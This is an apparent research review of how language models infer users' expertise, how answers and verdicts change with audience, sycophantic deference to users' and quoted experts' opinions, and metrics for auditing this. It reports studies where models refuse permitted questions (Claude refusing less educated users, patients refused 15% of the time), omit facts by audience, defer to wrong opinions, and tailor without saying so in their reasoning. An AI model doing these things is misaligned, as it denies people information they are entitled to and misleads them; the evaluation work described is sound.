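If users don't state their credentials, a model can tailor its answers to their expertise only by inferring it from the conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an estimate of the user's education inside a chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They had AI systems write conversations in the role of users with different levels of schooling. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a trait from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The best probe identified the intended level of education in 96% of the conversations held back for testing.

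The researchers also showed the estimates to 19 real users as they chatted. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 had at least a college degree, so the study provides little evidence about whether the model would recognise someone who had left school early.

Chen and colleagues then directly pushed the estimate towards "college" or "some schooling" while the model answered 30 questions. Given only the answers, GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of the push every time. The estimate can therefore influence what the model writes.

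A stated credential may affect a model internally in a different way from an impression formed during a conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 13 user traits, including education, in three small open models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in real conversations and trained probes to predict its guesses. These probes scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on users who announced their traits scored about 0.98 on similar announcements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. A persona such as "I'm a pharmacist" may therefore be a poor test of how a model treats pharmacists who never mention their job.

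An experiment that edits a model's estimate of a user's education may also change what the model assumes about the user's income or intentions. When Holmov and colleagues altered one trait in Llama 3.1, the model's guess about that trait changed 78% of the time, and its guesses about unrelated traits changed 37% of the time.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that three models inferred users' traits from stereotyped topics, sometimes even after the user had stated otherwise. One model inferred that a man was a woman after he began discussing clothing design. The study didn't test education, but a model might similarly misjudge a pharmacist who chats casually about a sore back.

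A system can judge a user's expertise more reliably by asking questions than by guessing. The system described in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) asks users questions to find out what they know about a subject. Its estimates of their expertise were on average 288% more accurate than those of the best competing method, though users found overly difficult questions frustrating. Asking also shows users that the system is judging their knowledge, which gives them a chance to correct its judgment.

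A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it has taken the reader into account. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude models the names and email addresses of well-known AI researchers and other people. The models behaved slightly differently for the researchers, for example by giving other answers lower grades, yet they explicitly mentioned who the user was in their reasoning in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. They mentioned the user much more often when the prompt said that the user worked in AI alignment. An auditor who reads the reasoning is therefore more likely to catch tailoring to a stated credential than tailoring to a name the model recognises.

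### The smoking-cessation audit

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) directly compared answers for novices and experts. They tested six commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in April and May 2026. Their twelve personas combined four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) with three levels of expertise. They included a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, and a 40-year-old lung specialist who had secretly smoked for years.

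Each persona asked how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace and how to quit while pregnant. Gummies and necklaces are not approved treatments. The researchers asked every question five times with no further instructions and five times with a system prompt, which produced 2,880 responses in all. A program searched each response for words indicating seven kinds of fact: nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit-lines and stopping "cold turkey".

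Without the special prompt, five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than novices. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet, which gave experts an average of 2.74 of the seven facts and novices 4.17. In one answer to the pulmonologist, it included only two of the facts and discussed the shame felt by healthcare providers who smoke. GPT-5.5 was the exception, giving experts an average of 4.92 facts and novices 4.72.

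The models may have left out basic facts because experts would already know them. If so, some omissions would be harmless, since a lung specialist doesn't need to be told that nicotine patches exist. But as Yousefi and colleagues point out, the specialist may know about varenicline, a prescription drug that helps people stop smoking, but never have considered taking it. The model also can't check whether the user really is a lung specialist.

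Novices were also worse off because all six models were more likely to give them phrases such as "talk to your doctor" or "tell a trusted adult". With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69% of answers to novices contained such a phrase, compared with 26% of answers to experts. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 61% and 9%.

Whether the answers named prescription drugs depended more on the reader's age than on their expertise. The models named them 32 to 67 percentage points less often to teenagers than to the age group that was given those names most often. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to the two oldest groups.

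Yousefi and colleagues warn against attributing any of these gaps to age or expertise alone. The retired personas had smoked for decades, while one of the teenagers had only recently moved from vaping to cigarettes. The experts differed in occupation, and several said they struggled with a habit they understood professionally, which may have prompted sympathy instead of information. The audit also had no version without a persona, so it can't show whether experts received fewer facts than they would have without one, or novices received more. The significance tests measured the effect of the special prompt, so it is unclear how far the smaller gaps between novices and experts exceed random variation.

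Word matching adds further uncertainty because the program couldn't tell whether a fact was correct and might have missed facts expressed in technical language. Missing those facts could make answers to experts seem less informative than they were. The Claude models wrote answers of similar length for both groups, which counts against the idea that they condensed the same facts for experts, but nobody scored the answers by hand to check.

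### The factual floor and its limits

The special prompt set what Yousefi and colleagues call a factual floor, the core medical facts that every user should receive when relevant. It told the model to name nicotine replacement products and prescription drugs, and to cover withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. It forbade omitting drug names because the user seemed young, or shortening an answer because the user seemed inexpert. The model could still adapt its tone, vocabulary and examples. The table compares the models' answers with and without the prompt.

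| Model | Facts for experts compared with novices, no prompt | Teen answers naming prescription drugs, no prompt | Teen answers naming them, with prompt | Change in facts per answer with prompt, pregnancy question excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | −0.99 | 57% | 100% | +0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet | −1.43 | 50% | 97% | +1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.53 | 47% | 93% | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.34 | 15% | 87% | +1.37 |
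| GPT-5.5 | +0.20 | 22% | 83% | +1.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.52 | 55% | 75% | −0.61 |

The prompt reduced the age gap in naming prescription drugs to ten points or less in every model. It narrowed the expertise gap in only three of the five models that had given experts fewer facts. Grok's answers became more consistent across ages but less complete. Their average length fell from 622 words to 296, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, despite an instruction in the prompt to include them. A developer would need to test such a prompt on each model separately.

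The prompt also named five of the seven kinds of fact that the program counted, so the score was likely to rise even if the models had learned nothing about treating readers alike. A prompt that asked for the same facts for everyone, without listing them, would better test whether a general rule is enough.

Giving everyone the same content isn't always right, either. US regulators have not approved prescription drugs for smoking cessation in adolescents. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues guidance on preventive care, does not recommend them for that group because evidence is lacking, not because they have been proven harmful. A recent trial found that varenicline helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that a good answer to a 16-year-old could name the drugs and explain why they are not the first choice at that age. A floor should therefore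 take account of age and require the same facts only for users covered by the same medical guidance.

The pregnancy question shows why an evaluator has to read the answers as well as count words. The prompt prohibited recommending nicotine replacement or prescription drugs to pregnant users. Grok mostly stopped naming the drugs, while the other five models kept naming them but warned against them. The program scored warnings and recommendations the same way. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that none of the answers given under the prompt recommended a prescription drug during pregnancy.

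A developer can also build a system that checks every answer against the same evidence, whoever the reader is. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for software that predicts a person's risk of diabetes or stroke. One fixed record holds the prediction and the factors behind it. One AI component uses the record to plan an explanation for a patient, clinician or data scientist, another writes it, and a third compares the draft with the record. In one case, the third component rejected a draft for a patient that listed high blood pressure as a reason for a positive stroke prediction, when it had counted against that prediction. This approach works when developers can write down the relevant evidence in advance, which is harder for an assistant that takes any question.

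### Earlier evidence about less educated users

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed less educated, according to *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The 2022 study described users as "very educated" or "very uneducated", used a single set of questions, and tested models that were not publicly available. It gave no results for users without a description.

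Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, with and without a short user biography before each question. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users than when they saw no biography. On school science questions, the drop was clear only for Claude, and accuracy fell furthest for less educated users who were also non-native English speakers.

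Claude also refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. In one refusal, it told the user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It could answer such questions, since it gave other users the right answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on ratings from people who know little about a subject may be part of the cause, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledge that many of the biographies were AI-written caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

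All three models are now more than two years old, and the later evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found lower-quality answers to less fluent prompts, and *Who's Asking?* found reduced knowledge content in answers to patients. Both results are consistent with the 2024 findings. In the smoking audit, however, novices usually received more facts than experts. None of these later studies repeats the 2024 comparison of accuracy by education, so they can't show whether current models still have the problem.

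The findings also don't contradict each other. A multiple-choice test measures whether an answer is right and can't detect missing background, while the smoking audit counted topics and didn't check whether the statements about them were true. A model could give novices longer lists of facts and still make more mistakes when answering their questions.

### Which losses an evaluator would notice

In *Who's Asking?*, models refused 15% of patients' questions, 5% of practitioners' and 8% of those that stated no role. A lay rater can easily see a refusal but may still approve of it if it sounds prudent. Condescension is also visible, and a rater will probably mark it down.

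The same rater has a harder time catching a wrong answer or an omission. A teenager who has never heard of varenicline can't know that an adult would have been told about it. An expert could notice that basic facts are missing but may not mind, because the expert already knows them. The expert would then approve an answer that could leave a layperson without information they need.

Each reader normally sees only the answer written for them, so an expert may never see what lay readers receive. For the ibuprofen question, an evaluator should show pharmacists both the answer written for a pharmacist and the one written for an office manager, without saying which is which. The pharmacists can then mark any error or missing warning that would matter to the 75-year-old mother.

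## Checking whether the verdict follows the reader's opinion or status

An assistant can give two readers the same facts but different verdicts. Researchers test for this by adding "I am a cardiologist" or "I am a cardiologist and I think the answer is B" to a question with a known answer. These two additions should have different effects, though both can look like tests of deference to experts.

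A reader's credential alone is not evidence about the answer, so the verdict should not change with it if the patient and the question stay the same. A cardiologist's opinion about a heart drug is evidence, because cardiologists are right about heart drugs more often than chance, and an assistant that ignored it would also be making a mistake.

### How far an opinion should move the verdict

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the justified change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B a probability of 0.20. Someone who is right 85% of the time on such questions says B. That person would say B 85% of the time if B were right, and 15% of the time, by mistake, if A were right. The new probability of A is therefore:

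(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 0.41

The verdict should switch narrowly to B. If the person is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives A a probability of about 0.77, and the verdict should stay with A. On a two-answer question, the model should change sides only when the person's reliability is higher than its own confidence, which is 80% here.

By this standard, a model is sycophantic if it shifts more than the rule allows, or if its shift is unrelated to the person's reliability. A model that drops to 0.41 no matter who says B treats a novice's guess as expert advice. If it stays at 0.80 no matter who says B, it isn't sycophantic, but it ignores the expert's correction.

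The calculation assumes that the model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.80. It also assumes that the person and the model make their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same outdated textbook, for example, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

The credential also has to be credible, since anyone can type "I am a cardiologist". Suppose the model gives the claim a 60% chance of being true, and an impostor would be right 55% of the time. The person's expected reliability is then 73%, and A falls only to about 0.60.

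Most experiments use questions with four or more options, where guessing succeeds less often, so a given accuracy is stronger evidence. With four options, the person who is right 55% of the time would lower the probability of A to about 0.68, if the wrong answers were all equally tempting.

In most of these experiments the stated opinion is wrong, but a model that adopts it is not necessarily being sycophantic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) points out that good evidence can favour a wrong answer, so it is fair to judge the model only by the evidence available when it answered.

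### A credential with no opinion attached

Few experiments isolate status, but Kelley and Riedl (2026) came close in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models user personas that described age, job, education, intelligence and personality. One task used 250 Reddit disputes in which the site's users had blamed the person asking. Another model compared the answers written with and without a persona.

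Adding a persona did not change how much responsibility the answers attributed. Answers with a persona attributed more responsibility than answers without one in 50.3% of comparisons, and no model differed significantly from an even split. The tone did change. Answers with a persona were more emotionally validating in 64% of comparisons and more hedged in 68%, so a rater who went by tone could easily think the verdict had softened.

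Kelley and Riedl drew the personas at random, however, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. If a model blamed educated users more and uneducated users less, the average would still be about 50%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who compared specific levels of education, found differences in accuracy even though the users had stated no opinion. An evaluator should therefore compare a cardiologist directly with an office manager, not only some persona with none.

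Personas had more effect when the user disagreed. In debates where the user said "I strongly disagree", answers with a persona were more open to the user's position in 73% of comparisons. The researchers had assigned the positions the models defended, so a model could concede without abandoning a true claim. On factual questions, Kelley and Riedl report that models changed their answers because the user challenged them, and that the persona did not systematically add to these changes.

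In ten-round debates with one model, a persona alone did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often, but rebuttals built on the persona's supposed life experience multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Those rebuttals combined status with something that looked like evidence, so it is unclear which of the two persuaded the model.

### Opinions that count whoever holds them

Much of this research grew out of the 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, which showed that a user's mistaken opinion could change a model's answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether the user's expertise affected this, using seven small open models and multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option.

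The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. A model guessing at random among four options would have agreed about 25% of the time.

The researchers then had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. Llama 3.1 agreed with 48.7% of the beginners' wrong answers and 45.8% of the experts'. Wang and colleagues say that expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4 points in any model, but their detailed results show a rise of about 7 points for Pythia. The models clearly fail the Bayesian standard, because they shifted a long way toward every group's answers and hardly distinguished between people whose opinions deserved very different weight.

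To find the cause, Wang and colleagues estimated which answer two of the models would have given at each layer, or stage, of their computation. In Llama, the early layers favoured neither answer. When the user gave no opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed in the later layers. When the user gave one, that preference never became strong, and from about layer 19 the model favoured the user's answer.

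The researchers also copied Llama's internal state from a run without an opinion into a run with one, which reduced agreement with the user, while the reverse swap increased it. But they made the swap at the last of Llama's 32 layers, just before the model produces its answer, so we can learn little from it about where the opinion first took effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) suggests that the effect starts in a small set of components in the early layers, which carry the user's opinion however the user phrases it.

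Wang and colleagues argue that expertise had no effect because the models do not represent it. The models' internal states for beginners, intermediates and experts largely overlapped. That conclusion may be too strong, since Chen and colleagues' probes could read a user's education from the internal state of an older Llama model. Models may represent a user's expertise without using it to decide how much weight to give the user's opinion.

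### Why other studies find that authority matters

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave three small models questions from the US medical licensing exam, each followed by a wrong hint that someone "thinks the answer is B". Accuracy fell to between 15% and 34% when the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, but barely changed when it was attributed to a first-year medical student. The effect clearly followed seniority in all three models, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper describes the questions as ones the models had answered correctly, yet reports accuracy of roughly 60% without a hint.

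Both teams tested Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, so differences between models can't explain the conflict. Joswin and colleagues point to the prompts, since theirs used recognised medical titles, while Wang and colleagues' mostly described levels of skill. Joswin and colleagues also matched the title to the question, whereas they say the earlier study could pair a statistics novice with a question on quantum computing. Their prompts also quoted a third person, while the users in Wang and colleagues' prompts mainly vouched for themselves.

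Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, help separate these explanations. They tested 14 open models on about 42,000 short factual questions, phrasing the user's opinion in 21 ways. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between users who claimed expertise in the question's subject ("I am an expert in this area"), expertise in an unrelated subject, or no expertise. But quoting "an expert in this area" who was wrong cut accuracy by 16 points compared with asking the question alone.

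Wang and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. When they repeated their test in the third person, expertise did matter for several models, including Llama and Qwen, although the paper's conclusions hardly mention this.

| Study | Whose expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The user's own | Llama agreed with 49% of beginners' wrong answers and 46% of experts' |
| Wang and colleagues | A third person's | Llama agreed with 24% of beginners' wrong answers and 35% of experts' |
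| Seo and colleagues | The user's own | Accuracy varied by at most 2 points with the expertise claimed |
| Seo and colleagues | A quoted expert's | Accuracy fell 16 points when the expert was wrong |
| Joswin and colleagues | A quoted physician's | Accuracy fell to 15–34%, from roughly 60% |

The rows use different measures, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared, but much of the disagreement comes from whose expertise the prompt mentions. The position of the claim also matters. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), all five models deferred more, by up to 9.9 points, when an authority's wrong claim came after the question instead of before it. Position can't explain everything, because Seo and colleagues also put the opinion after the question and still found that the user's own expertise hardly mattered. None of these studies compared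 a formal title with a description of skill while keeping everything else the same, so that part of Joswin and colleagues' argument remains open.

A model has little reason to treat quoted and claimed expertise so differently. "A physician thinks the answer is B" and "I am a physician and I think the answer is B" are both unverified sentences typed by the user. A lay rater with a mistaken belief could therefore get more agreement from the model by attributing it to a doctor.

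Seo and colleagues found that a wrong opinion lowered accuracy more when the prompt presented it as shared with the model than when the prompt attributed it to an expert. Accuracy fell by 29 points when the prompt said "we think the answer is X", with X being wrong, and asked what "we" think. They caution that this wording may lead a model to continue a scenario in which it has already agreed.

### When the model was unsure to begin with

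The Bayesian calculation starts from the model's own confidence, which the studies above mostly did not measure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured it in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* by asking seven models each question 50 or 100 times and recording how much the answers varied. They then let each model choose an answer, offered it a new option that was always wrong, and asked it to keep its answer or switch.

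On economics questions, the models switched 10% of the time on average when their repeated answers had been unanimous and 38% of the time when they had not. The gap was smaller on medical diagnosis, where the rates were 29% and 40%. For GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9% in economics, but 16.6% and 18.1% in diagnosis.

Some switching by unsure models may be reasonable. On a two-answer question, a model that is 60% confident should change its mind when someone who is right 65% of the time disagrees. A model that is 99% confident should lower its confidence only to about 95%, even when the person is right 85% of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore call switching after unanimous answers "pure sycophancy" and treat the rest as driven by uncertainty.

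A model can repeat the same answer 100 times and still be wrong, so unanimous answers don't show that its confidence is justified. In the main experiment, the user expressed no opinion and only asked the model to consider another option. A model that switches its answer in that situation is suggestible, but it is not clear that it is deferring to anyone's opinion.

The researchers then compared this neutral wording with an assertive one ("I believe the correct answer is…") and an authoritative one, which attributed the suggestion to the attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more as the wording grew more authoritative. For Mistral and Qwen, authority raised switching even after unanimous answers, while for GPT-5.4 it mainly changed how switching rose with uncertainty. Guo and colleagues describe this as the effect of the user's perceived expertise,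 but the authority was again someone other than the user. The result therefore fits the pattern for quoted experts and does not contradict Wang and colleagues.

### Whether deference follows reliability

Shapira and colleagues tested the benchmark's central prediction on newer models, two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5. They told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time and had it endorse a wrong answer. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. They shifted in the right direction, but we can't tell whether they shifted by the right amount without knowing each model's starting probability.

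The same models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed friend or acquaintance. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference by asking six models for probabilities in three conditions: with no opinion, with a named third person's opinion and with the user's opinion. If a model's estimate started at 50%, attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third person would raise it to about 52% for GPT-4o mini and about 76% for the smallest Llama model. The method isolates favouritism towards the user, but a model that overrated everyone's opinion equally would score zero.

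Models may defer to a user's opinion to gain approval or because they give too much weight to anything in the prompt. To test which, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong opinion had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see what. This is evidence against a calculated attempt to please, but training on human approval could still have caused a habit that might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

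Current models also differ widely in how much a user's attitude affects them when the user offers no new evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured this with questions about 349 claims, phrased to sound sceptical, neutral or convinced, and excluded prompts that contained new evidence. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 and GLM-5.2 scored 28 in conversation. A model with a score of 28 that gives a claim a 50% chance of being true when the user sounds undecided would give it about 65% when the user sounds 90% sure.

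Every model scored higher when users assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a sign or a report. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and GLM-5.2's to 70. A rater who asks "Is this safe?" may therefore get a more independent verdict than one who asks for a leaflet explaining why it is safe.

A low score is not enough, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that never changes its answer would also get one. Shapira and colleagues found evidence of a trade-off between resisting users' suggestions and accepting credible ones. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and it was more resistant even when the suggestion would have corrected a mistake. Instructions to be less sycophantic reduced both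 kinds of deference.

In two small open models, agreeing with users and accepting corrections from reliable sources relied on some of the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). When Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users, the models also accepted fewer such corrections. Their general abilities stayed largely intact.

### Testing a particular assistant

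An evaluator can combine these designs by first having the assistant answer each question many times with no persona, which gives a rough starting probability for each option. The assistant then answers when given only a person's credential, only their opinion, and both. The evaluator states how often the person is right, as Shapira and colleagues did, because a credential such as "cardiologist" doesn't specify that rate.

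The opinions should be right about as often as their stated reliability implies. If they are always wrong, an assistant that ignores every opinion will score best. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) includes correct and incorrect endorsements by people ranging from high-school students to professors.

Prompts that test the effect of status should differ only in the person's status. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the layperson says "I read online that" and the nurse cites clinical experience, so the claimed source of the information changes too. Whether the assistant can see its earlier answer also matters. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models were more overconfident, compared with an ideal Bayesian observer, when they could see their first answer.

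When a pharmacist and an office manager ask the ibuprofen question without giving an opinion, the assistant should advise both against the drug equally often, apart from random variation. If each then says the combination is safe, the pharmacist's view should count for more. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant for physicians should be more open to correction than one for patients. That makes sense for opinions about drugs, provided the system has verified that the user is a physician. But when a patient corrects the assistant about which tablets they take, the verdict should change.

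## Scoring how far answers stay the same across audiences

Suppose an evaluator asks an assistant whether a 75-year-old mother who takes lisinopril and a water tablet can have ibuprofen for a week. The evaluator asks 20 times as a pharmacist and 20 times as an office manager, and probably no two of the 40 answers match word for word. Audience-invariance is the degree to which the verdict, the material claims and the stated confidence stay the same when only the reader changes. To measure it, the evaluator has to compare claims instead of wording, because a switch from "renal" to "kidney" should not change the score, while a missing warning should lower it.

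### Listing and weighting the claims

Researchers have used lists of facts to evaluate question-answering systems since 2003. As Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Great Nugget Recall*, an assessor lists short facts that belong in a good answer, separates the vital ones from those that are merely good to have, and checks every answer against the list.

For the ibuprofen question, pharmacists should write the list of claims before they see any answers, thinking about the patient rather than the person asking. A pharmacist who pictures an office manager reading the answer might leave out the loss of blood-pressure control as too technical. The list would then contain the difference that the evaluator is trying to measure. The pharmacists also weight each claim by how much it could change a reasonable reader's decision, and the weights add up to 1.

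If all criteria count equally, an answer that omits a kidney warning loses no more points than one that omits a pleasantry. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 medical cases, and the paper acknowledges that equal weighting doesn't capture how much errors differ in severity. Long lists of criteria are also hard to satisfy. When other physicians answered 285 of the cases, their answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. A good answer can therefore have low coverage, so the difference in coverage between two audiences is easier to interpret than the coverage for either one.

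Experts won't fully agree on what belongs in the list. For *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simplify 104 abstracts of medical trials and asked two annotators per abstract to mark lost information that might matter to a patient. The annotators agreed only moderately about which sentences had lost something (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and much less about the exact words. An evaluator should have at least two pharmacists set the weights separately, then check whether the result depends on whose weights are used.

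### Marking claims that survive in altered form

The next step is to split each answer into single claims. "Ibuprofen can harm her kidneys, especially with a water tablet" contains two, one about the kidneys and one about the combination. A marker then records whether each listed claim is present, absent or contradicted. Contradiction needs its own mark because someone who hears nothing about water tablets might still ask, while someone who hears that they protect the kidneys probably won't.

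Claims that remain in an answer but become weaker or stronger are hard to score. About 74% of the losses that Trienes and colleagues' annotators found were oversimplifications, and 26% were deletions. In one example, the original text said that an exercise programme improved the function of the inner lining of the arm's main artery, but the plain version said it improved "arm function". A lenient marker would count that claim as present. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gives an example of a claim that became too strong. The reference material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but the model answered that the score needed is 6.5. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which examines what models keep when they compress their notes, likewise treats losing a claim's stated standing and dropping the claim as different failures.

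Qualifiers seem especially likely to be lost or changed when a text is rewritten. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off in earlier work, in which simpler medical text is easier to read but omits or distorts clinically important qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models: dropping a quantity, so that "many patients" became "patients", changing a past-tense result into a present-tense rule, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

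For full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim of this kind were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in one by human experts. For abstracts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds compared with a simple request for a summary. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the figures may not describe current systems. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the source, not errors, so some of the broader claims may well have been true.

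Neither study compared answers for lay and expert readers, so neither measures the size of an audience gap. They do show that a marker has to watch for answers that state only part of a listed claim. If the claim is that ibuprofen's kidney risk is higher for someone on a diuretic, then "ibuprofen damages the kidneys" doesn't include it. Pradeep and colleagues mark such cases as partial support and give them no credit in their strict score. Giving no credit is the safer rule here too, provided the evaluator reports how many partial marks each audience's answers received.

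### The formulas, with a worked example

The table uses invented figures for the ibuprofen question. Each inclusion rate is the share of 20 answers in which a marker found the claim.

| Claim | Weight | Lay inclusion | Expert inclusion | Weight × absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with lisinopril can harm the kidneys | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
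| The risk is higher with a diuretic | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| A safer alternative exists | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| People often tolerate short use | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00 |

*Weighted coverage* is the sum, over all claims, of weight times inclusion rate:

Lay: (0.30 × 1.0) + (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.4) + (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.10 × 0.3) = 0.755

Expert: (0.30 × 1.0) + (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.9) + (0.15 × 0.4) + (0.10 × 0.3) = 0.795

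The *net gap* is expert coverage minus lay coverage, or 0.04. On that figure, the assistant treats the two readers almost alike.

The *absolute gap* is the sum of each claim's weight times the absolute difference in its inclusion rate. It is 0.16, the total of the last column, which is four times the net gap because two opposite omissions nearly cancel in the net figure. The office manager, whose mother takes a diuretic, usually isn't told that the diuretic raises the risk. The pharmacist is told about a safer alternative less often than the office manager is. A pharmacist can probably think of paracetamol unaided, but the office manager can't supply the missing warning, so the evaluator should publish the rows as well as the total. The choice of weights matters little here. If all five claims counted equally, the net gap would be 0.02 and the absolute gap 0.18.

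Some of the 0.16 is due to chance. At these rates, two batches of 20 answers to the same reader typically differ by about 0.07 in absolute terms. Subtracting this noise floor leaves 0.09 for the effect of the audience. This estimate is conservative because chance inflates small differences more than large ones.

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the evaluator can pool the 40 answers, split them randomly into two groups of 20, and recompute the gap, repeating this several thousand times. If the claims vary independently, random groups would differ by more than about 0.12 only one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.16 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the net gap of 0.04 is about what chance would produce. With 100 answers per audience, the noise floor would fall to about 0.03.

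The remaining measures cover contradictions, verdicts and confidence. The *contradiction rate* for an audience is the sum, over all claims, of each claim's weight times the share of answers that contradict it. If one lay answer in 20 says that ibuprofen won't affect the mother's blood-pressure treatment, the lay rate is 0.25 (the claim's weight) × 0.05, or 0.0125. A figure that small is easy to overlook, so a pharmacist should read every answer that contradicts a claim, however low the rate.

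The *verdict distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each verdict occurs. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no verdict in common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the answers fall out like this:

| Verdict | Lay answers | Expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid it | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Ask her doctor first | 7 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
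| Fine for a week | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.25. With so few answers, chance alone would give about 0.16, and random groups would quite often reach 0.25. These 40 answers are enough to suggest that the claims depend on the reader, but not that the verdict does.

The *confidence shift* is the average confidence stated to experts minus the average stated to lay readers. Raters can read each verdict and estimate, from 0 to 100, how sure the assistant sounds. If the averages are 70 for pharmacists and 85 for office managers, the shift is −15, which means the assistant sounds surer when it answers lay readers. The comparison should cover only answers with the same verdict. Otherwise, a change in what the assistant recommends could look like a change in how sure it is.

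Counting hedging phrases is a poor substitute for raters. In the smoking audit, Yousefi and colleagues listed phrases such as "see your doctor" as both hedges and redirections, so a high hedge count could reflect either doubt or referrals.

Merging these measures into one index could obscure a changed verdict when the claims match well. Relying on one question with five claims is also risky. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, the measured effect for one model rose from 3.7 to 15.3 percentage points when the test covered sixty claims instead of ten. An evaluator should average absolute gaps over many questions, not signed gaps, which can cancel between questions just as they do between claims.

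### Automating the marking

A modest audit of 100 questions, with 40 answers to each and five claims per question, requires 20,000 marks, so most evaluators will want to automate the marking.

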